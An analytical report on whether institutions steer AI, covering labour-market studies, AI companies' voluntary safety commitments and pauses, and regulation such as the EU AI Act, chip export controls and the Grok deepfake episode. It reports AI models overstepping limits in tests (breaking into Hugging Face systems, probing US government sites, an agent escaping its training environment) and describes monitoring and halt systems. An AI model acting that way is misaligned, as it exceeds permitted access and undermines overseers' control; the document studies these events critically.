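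Even if wages were flat, weak unions may not have been the reason. In Allen's explanation, wages lagged and then recovered without any change in politics. New machines increased the demand for capital, so profits rose first, and wages caught up once owners had reinvested enough of those profits. England's population also roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and the long wars with France made food expensive. If Allen is right, wages would have lagged under a wide range of laws, although earlier factory laws could still have kept children out of the mills.

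Britain's technology, laws and population all changed together, so there is no British comparison like the one between German areas with strong and weak unions. *Power and Progress* is therefore more convincing about what happened than about what would have happened under other rules. Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments to steer innovation towards tools that help workers. Officials would have to recognise such tools in advance, but few people in 1780 could have predicted the railway.

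### Early evidence on AI and work

Researchers can't yet compare decades of AI use under different institutions. For its *Human Development Report 2025*, the UNDP surveyed people in 21 countries about what they expected from AI. About half thought it could automate their job, but six in ten expected it to create opportunities for them, and only 13% feared that it would lead to job losses. In countries with low or medium levels of development, 70% expected it to make them more productive. The survey didn't measure AI's actual effects. The report's development data are less encouraging, since the gap between the richest and poorest countries had widened for four years in a row, although that trend began before many people used AI.

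Two studies from 2025 come closer to a comparison between countries. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs.

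Collective agreements cover most Danish workers but only about one in nine American workers, so institutions might explain the difference. But Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily. The two studies also measured different things, and an average across all ages can hide a decline among young workers.

Evidence from companies has a similar weakness. An OECD survey of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, published in 2023, found that workers were more positive about AI where employers had consulted staff about it. Consultation may not be the cause, because employers who consult their staff may also treat them well in other ways.

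In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US. It found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that companies were hiring fewer people rather than laying them off.

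The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend chosen. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, extends the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and finds a gap twice as large. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November 2022, the month in which employment in the main white-collar industries peaked, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

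AI could still have deepened the decline later. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the whole economy. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) reports that graduates in the affected subjects are taking jobs in shops and restaurants. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks new research on graduates strengthens the case that AI is partly responsible, but that technology companies' earlier over-hiring also played a role.

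Other surveys, however, found more gains than losses. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,500 executives. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% hired more entry-level workers in 2025 and 13% hired fewer. The survey counts employers rather than jobs, so cuts at a few very large companies could outweigh growth at many small ones. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer poll of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 9% credited it with a promotion. A poll of workers misses people who were never hired.

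Job openings also rose by 214,000 in October 2026. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) notes that finance and professional services led the increase. One month of openings is weak evidence, and the hiring rate did not change.

AI might also affect pay before it affects jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use it most, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest for low earners, and there was no measurable fall for top earners. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. That would fit *Power and Progress*, since low-paid workers usually have the least bargaining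 power. But low-paid Americans received unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could produce the same pattern.

If AI is reducing American hiring, it is mainly hurting people starting their careers, the same group that bore most of the adjustment to robots in Germany. Yet the United States has much weaker unions than Germany, and its layoff rate was still close to a historic low in October 2026. Under many different labor rules, companies may prefer hiring fewer beginners to firing existing staff, because it is cheaper and less painful. Laws that protect existing staff would then do little for people who never get a first job. Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three American presidents, proposes spending some of the revenue from AI on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services, which could help those people find work.

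## What AI companies' own commitments have changed

Courts, unions and tax systems restrain companies, and AI companies have also promised to restrain themselves, for example by testing models before release, protecting them from theft, or stopping work if the danger becomes too great. If these promises work, developers can steer AI without waiting for governments. But a kept promise may have changed nothing, since the company might have done the same thing without it.

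### Scores for the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

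The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, 13%. Companies did best on helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. Half of them made no image or audio models and so met much of this commitment automatically, but the other half still averaged 84%. The worst area was protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores.)

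These scores could be too low, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. The scores could also be too high. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

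The larger problem is that the scores don't show why companies acted. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also advertises the models. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

A fairer test would score companies before and after signing and compare their gains with those of similar companies that never signed. Suppose signatories rose from 30% to 53% while the others rose from 20% to 38%. Signing would then account for only about 5 of the signatories' 23 points, because the others gained 18 without promising anything. Nobody has published such a comparison for the White House commitments.

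### The frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a framework, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will use if a model gains them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already recommended that companies be ready to pause development or release if those safeguards were missing.

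Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and 12 of them published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Bengio and colleagues also count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most AI risk management is still voluntary.

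The frameworks differ in the dangers they cover and in what they require of a company. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI's also covered AI that speeds up AI research. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. An internal group advises on which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

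The Seoul promise probably influenced Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, or at least the timing of their frameworks. All three published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The promise can't have caused Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, or OpenAI's, which OpenAI (2025) dates to December 2023, because both came earlier.

There is also evidence that companies act on such policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A good framework would require such precautions even without proof of danger. But the companies still released the models, so these cases don't show what a company would do if its framework prohibited a release.

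### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy went further than most by committing the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and promised more public reporting about risks instead. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections. This is much the same reasoning as in the race models, where one careful team achieves little by itself.

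On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures could damage Anthropic's reputation, one of the few penalties for abandoning a voluntary promise, but they aren't evidence that the February decision made its models more dangerous.

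Anthropic dropped the promise in February, but in April it still held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public. Whether a company holds back doesn't depend only on whether it has promised to.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in a September essay. His call is consistent with the February decision, since a joint slowdown wouldn't put a careful company at a disadvantage, but it also leaves each company free to wait for the others. The leading companies had already signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by August. That month, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described "pacing" as the blander term and noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

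*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for companies to act collectively and for governments to change the companies' incentives. Both companies therefore doubt that separate promises are enough, but they also have an interest in rules that bind their competitors.

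### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, it halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

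OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work brought "great cost and delays". Automated monitors now check a model's internal activity, written reasoning and tool use, and they use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If a company with a fixed number of chips monitored everything this way, it would have about 83% of its computing power left for the work itself.

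The framework seems to have influenced some of this. As soon as OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools, in line with its written promise to apply safeguards during development. But the Hugging Face break-in had already happened by then, and OpenAI might have made the same changes without the framework. Axios reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

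The pause didn't delay Astra for long. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 11 September GPT-6 Astra was on sale, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

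OpenAI paused work again in late September after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

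On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, so the company may also have had political reasons. By November it was selling a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

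### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them.

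OpenAI can also stop a model faster than before. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes how long an agent kept running after it escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The models also stop if the system itself fails.

The two times aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false before they had to pause the work. If both steps took the full time, a model could run for about an hour before the 35 seconds started. OpenAI has reduced this delay for the most obvious danger by automatically stopping a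 job when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For subtler problems, noticing them and deciding what to do will take much longer than halting the job.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

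OpenAI judges its own safety cases, so their value depends on how well it judges them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Rost considers voluntary commitments by frontier companies the weakest of the six designs, but also the one actually in use for the most capable systems. These are one analyst's ratings, though OpenAI's framework clearly illustrates the weakness by letting the company's leaders overrule its safety advisers.

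### Doubts among staff

Employees can discourage a company from breaking its promises by objecting, resigning or talking to journalists. On 24 November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

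Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI's experience supports the first point, since the July break-in and the September escape both involved models in research or testing. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

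The report relies on what insiders told Axios and doesn't show how many employees share these fears. But the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that researchers can influence a release when they object. They have this influence partly because the companies need them, and they may lose some of it as AI does more of the research.

### Real choices or cheap ones?

On one reading, these are real choices with visible effects. OpenAI gave up computing power and weeks of training, delayed a product, and rebuilt the systems it uses to contain its models. If competition left companies no freedom at all, OpenAI couldn't have done this while its rivals kept working.

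A more sceptical reading is that companies restrain themselves only while they lose little by it. Neither of OpenAI's two announced pauses lasted more than two weeks, and both followed embarrassing incidents. The company was also short of computing power in September, and a pause in training costs less when paying customers can use some of the idle chips. Anthropic withdrew its original promise, which could have required it to stop for as long as its safety measures lagged, however much it lost by stopping.

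Companies can clearly pause for a few weeks and use the time to make their work safer. But no leading company has yet paused for many months while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic's stated reasons for changing its policy suggest that it wouldn't do so.

Pauses that threaten a company's position would be better evidence. A two-week pause uses up about an eighth of a four-month lead over a rival, but all of a two-week lead. The sceptical reading would look much weaker if companies kept pausing when a competitor was about to overtake them, and stronger if they paused only when they were comfortably ahead or had just had a public failure.

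Researchers could also compare how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta responded after their models entered real companies' systems during tests. If companies with strong promises responded no differently from those with weak ones, the promises probably had little effect. But four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the incidents differed in seriousness.

Internal records would be better evidence than public announcements of whether these commitments have changed what companies do. If a company published how often its safety reviews had delayed or blocked a model, outsiders could see whether the reviews ever overrode a commercial deadline. If the reviews had never blocked a model, that might mean every model was safe, or that nobody dared to block one. Old versions of the frameworks are also useful because they can show whether a company raised its danger threshold just as a model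 was about to cross it, which would let the company comply formally while avoiding the limit it had promised.

New laws make it harder to isolate the effect of companies' voluntary commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained in a separate framework how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that some of its internal practices go further. Those extra practices are the best place to look for the effect of a company's own commitments, because the law does not require them.

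## What laws and regulators have changed

Laws are an obvious way to steer AI because a company that breaks one may have to pay a fine or leave a market, whereas it can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. A new rule can change what companies write down, what they do, and what happens to people, but evidence of one change is often poor evidence of the others.

Most of the evidence on AI rules is about documents and company conduct, while the claim that AI outcomes depend on human choices is about what happens to people. A law against fake sexual images, for example, might lead a company to publish a risk assessment or make its chatbot refuse certain requests, and fewer people might then find fake nude pictures of themselves online. But the company could also publish the assessment without changing the chatbot, or users could switch to a chatbot that doesn't refuse.

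### What companies write down

Few governments outside the United States and China have binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

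Even when the law requires a company to assess its risks, the report can miss the main danger. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including the social network X, to assess the risks of their services. X's owner, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and had built it into the platform. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Within weeks of the end of 2025, X users had made thousands of such images with Grok.

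Staff may also take some duties more seriously than others. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop with about ten people in development and related jobs at an AI start-up where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The team discussed 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act. They prioritized those that would help users or their own work, and regarded duties to prove compliance as box-ticking. The workshop involved only one small company, whose products weren't in the Act's high-risk category. A company facing a large fine might care more about proving compliance.

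*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar aims. Employees have become more aware of this work, and companies have made it more routine and adopted more guidelines and software tools for it. But staff still often lack training, support from their organisation, and tools that suit their product. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are useful for learning what hinders staff, but they can't show whether the products became safer.

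### A study of 480 incidents

Records of AI failures provide evidence about companies without relying on their staff's accounts. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 with nine provisions from the EU's AI Act and data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. In 77% of incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a high-risk system is released.

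Companies' own monitoring detected 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and her co-authors judged that the company had at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement in 21 of the 24 incidents detected by companies (87.5%) and about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

The method produces part of this difference. The researchers used automated coding to decide whether a company had monitored its system, based on how the incident came to light and on words about monitoring in the reports. An incident that a company's monitors caught was therefore likely to count as compliant almost by definition.

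Another problem is that the database covers only failures that became public. Suppose well-run companies catch 1,000 faults and repair 980 of them without publicity. The 20 that reach the database may be the ones the companies were happy to disclose because they had handled them well. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that companies with internal monitoring may also be better run in other ways.

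The study also can't show what the AI Act has achieved, because the Act's monitoring requirement could not have applied to anyone before August 2026, so almost none of these companies were legally bound by it at the time. The results are more useful as a baseline. If, in a few years, companies' own monitors detect far more than 5% of public incidents, the law may have helped.

### Power over frontier models

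Governments gained new powers over the leading AI companies in 2026, and the United States used existing powers in a new way. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

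By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after the break-ins during testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. But the AI Act exempts research, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage of development when these incidents happened.

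In the United States, an executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5. Customers regained access to the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

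A government took a leading company's best models off the market for 19 days while the company's competitors kept selling theirs. This is strong evidence for the steering claim, at least in the short run, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that competition leaves nobody free to choose.

The withdrawal may have prevented serious attacks, or it may mainly have deprived defenders of a good tool for finding software flaws. To judge which, outsiders would need to know what danger officials saw and what Anthropic changed before the models came back. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework.

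### Chips for Chinese developers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are meant to slow the growth of AI capability there, whereas most AI rules govern how companies use the capability they have.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded to the first controls by designing the H800, which had slower connections between chips and so stayed within the limits. The United States banned its export to China about a year later. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which performed about as well as leading American models, on 2,048 H800s. Critics of the controls took this as proof that chip shortages had led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Supporters replied that Nvidia had sold the chips legally, so DeepSeek's success mainly showed that the first controls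 were too loose. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the ban on advanced chips, rather than money, was the company's problem.

Chinese companies have also evaded the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

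Other developers rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, from about six months to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips. This is a forecast made when the rule was new, by a company with an interest in seeing it relaxed.

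Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called U.S. export controls on AI chips a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred China to develop its own. Huang has a financial interest in the issue, because Nvidia loses sales under the controls. China had also been spending heavily on a domestic chip industry for years before the controls began in 2022, so they can't explain all of that effort. Supporters and critics could still both be right, because the controls might slow Chinese developers for several years and then leave them with suppliers that the United States can no longer restrict.

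In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Nobody can observe how far behind they would be without American chip export controls, so the gap doesn't show how well the controls work. American policy has also loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than it could sell there before, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

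Even clear proof that the controls slow China wouldn't show that they make people safer. In Gan's model of a leading AI company, a one-year lead greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe because the company uses that time for safety research. If American companies use their lead only to develop stronger models sooner, the controls may have changed who faces the danger first without reducing the danger.

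### Grok's images before and after January 2026

Some of the best before-and-after figures on a company's conduct concern Grok. In late 2025, X users could publicly ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and it would post the result in the same thread. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, also counted images of men and children, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children.

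Governments reacted quickly. According to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

On 8 January, X made its first change, limiting image-making on the platform to paying customers. On 14 January it announced new restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Researchers at Delft University of Technology later checked whether the abuse had stopped by examining about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok had made an image (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). The table lists the different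 counts.

| Dates | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All images Grok posted on X | 311,762 |
| 31 December–8 January | All images Grok posted on X | 4.4 million |
| 25 December–1 January | Share of images with people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 13–14 January | Share of images with people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Share of image conversations that produced a non-consensual intimate image | About 3% |

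The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell by at least four-fifths in about two weeks. The number of such images probably fell further, because Grok made far fewer images overall after X restricted the feature to paying customers. Conger and colleagues don't give a figure for that drop, but if the total halved, the number of images showing people in minimal clothing fell by at least 90%.

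The 3% is a narrower measure, so it doesn't show a further improvement. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. They found about 1,500 of these over the whole period they studied. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals, and about four-fifths appeared to be women. X's changes greatly reduced the abuse but did not end it.

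Legal pressure, public anger and fear of losing business all grew in the same fortnight, so it is hard to tell which led X to act. Comparing X with Grok's separate website and app helps a little. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January, after X's announcement, and that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The Digital Services Act did not cover the separate website and app. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains that Ofcom could do little about them either, because British law limits its power to investigate images that standalone chatbots create.

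One company therefore restricted the product that the platform laws covered and kept offering a more explicit one that they didn't cover. Legal pressure would explain this, but so would public anger, because everybody could see the images on X, while people made images with the other product in private.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired magazine had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

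None of the main investigations had produced a penalty by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when the regulator last updated it on 14 October, with no finding about Grok. During the investigation, X immediately fixed a fault after Ofcom noticed that some accounts could see pornography without their users having proved their age. The European Commission's case was also unresolved.

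X made its biggest changes while penalties were only a threat. The possible fines were large enough to matter, since Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public. If regulators close these cases without a penalty, the next company may take the threat less seriously.

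### Whether deepfakes moved to other sites

Restricting one service may not protect people if users go to another. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied this after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after a supplier withdrew its service.

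The two researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what deepfake activity would have been without the law and the shutdown, they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of activity in other kinds of pornography on the same sites. This mix had tracked deepfake activity closely before the two events. Afterwards, deepfake activity was at or above the estimate on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

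Users of MrDeepfakes probably moved, but the study covered only three sites, so it can't show that total activity stayed the same. Better and cheaper AI tools could also have increased deepfake activity, but not other pornography, even without the new law or the site's closure. One of the sites had started to grow before either event. The study also measured how people reacted to the new criminal offense and the closure before platforms had to remove images on request, because the law gave them until May 2026 to set up a system for doing so.

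The harm remains common in Europe too. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or about one in six of the women. "Associated with" is a broad category. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on pages that combined their biography or portrait with a link to a tool for making such images. The audit shows that current EU rules haven't stopped the abuse, but without an earlier count, it can't show whether they have reduced it.

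### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of people's data. In response, OpenAI told users more about how it handled their data, let Europeans object to its use in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April.

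Italy's ChatGPT ban also created a natural experiment, since programmers in neighbouring countries could still use it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the two groups on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. They also found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, such as Tor, which hides a user's location.

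Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which had a different result. They used data on more than 36,000 people to compare the four working days before the ban with the four after it. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer lost time on its mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky now call the evidence that Italians got round the ban "tentative".

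Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the four weeks of the ban. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found no loss. Uptake of new programming languages also fell by 8.4%. Access to ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that they did better without it.

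The studies may disagree partly because they differ in length. Programming projects take weeks, so a loss might not appear in four days. But a longer study also leaves more time for something else to change in only one country. GitHub Copilot, a specialised programming assistant, remained available in Italy, so both studies measured the effect of losing one tool rather than all AI.

None of these papers measures whether the ban protected people's data, which was its purpose. They estimate some of its drawbacks, and their estimates conflict. Nobody has shown how many Italians were better off because OpenAI changed its practices, or whether the regulator could have got the same changes without a ban.

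### Waymo and California's freeways

A safety rule can also keep people from a product that is safer than the alternative. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

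Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

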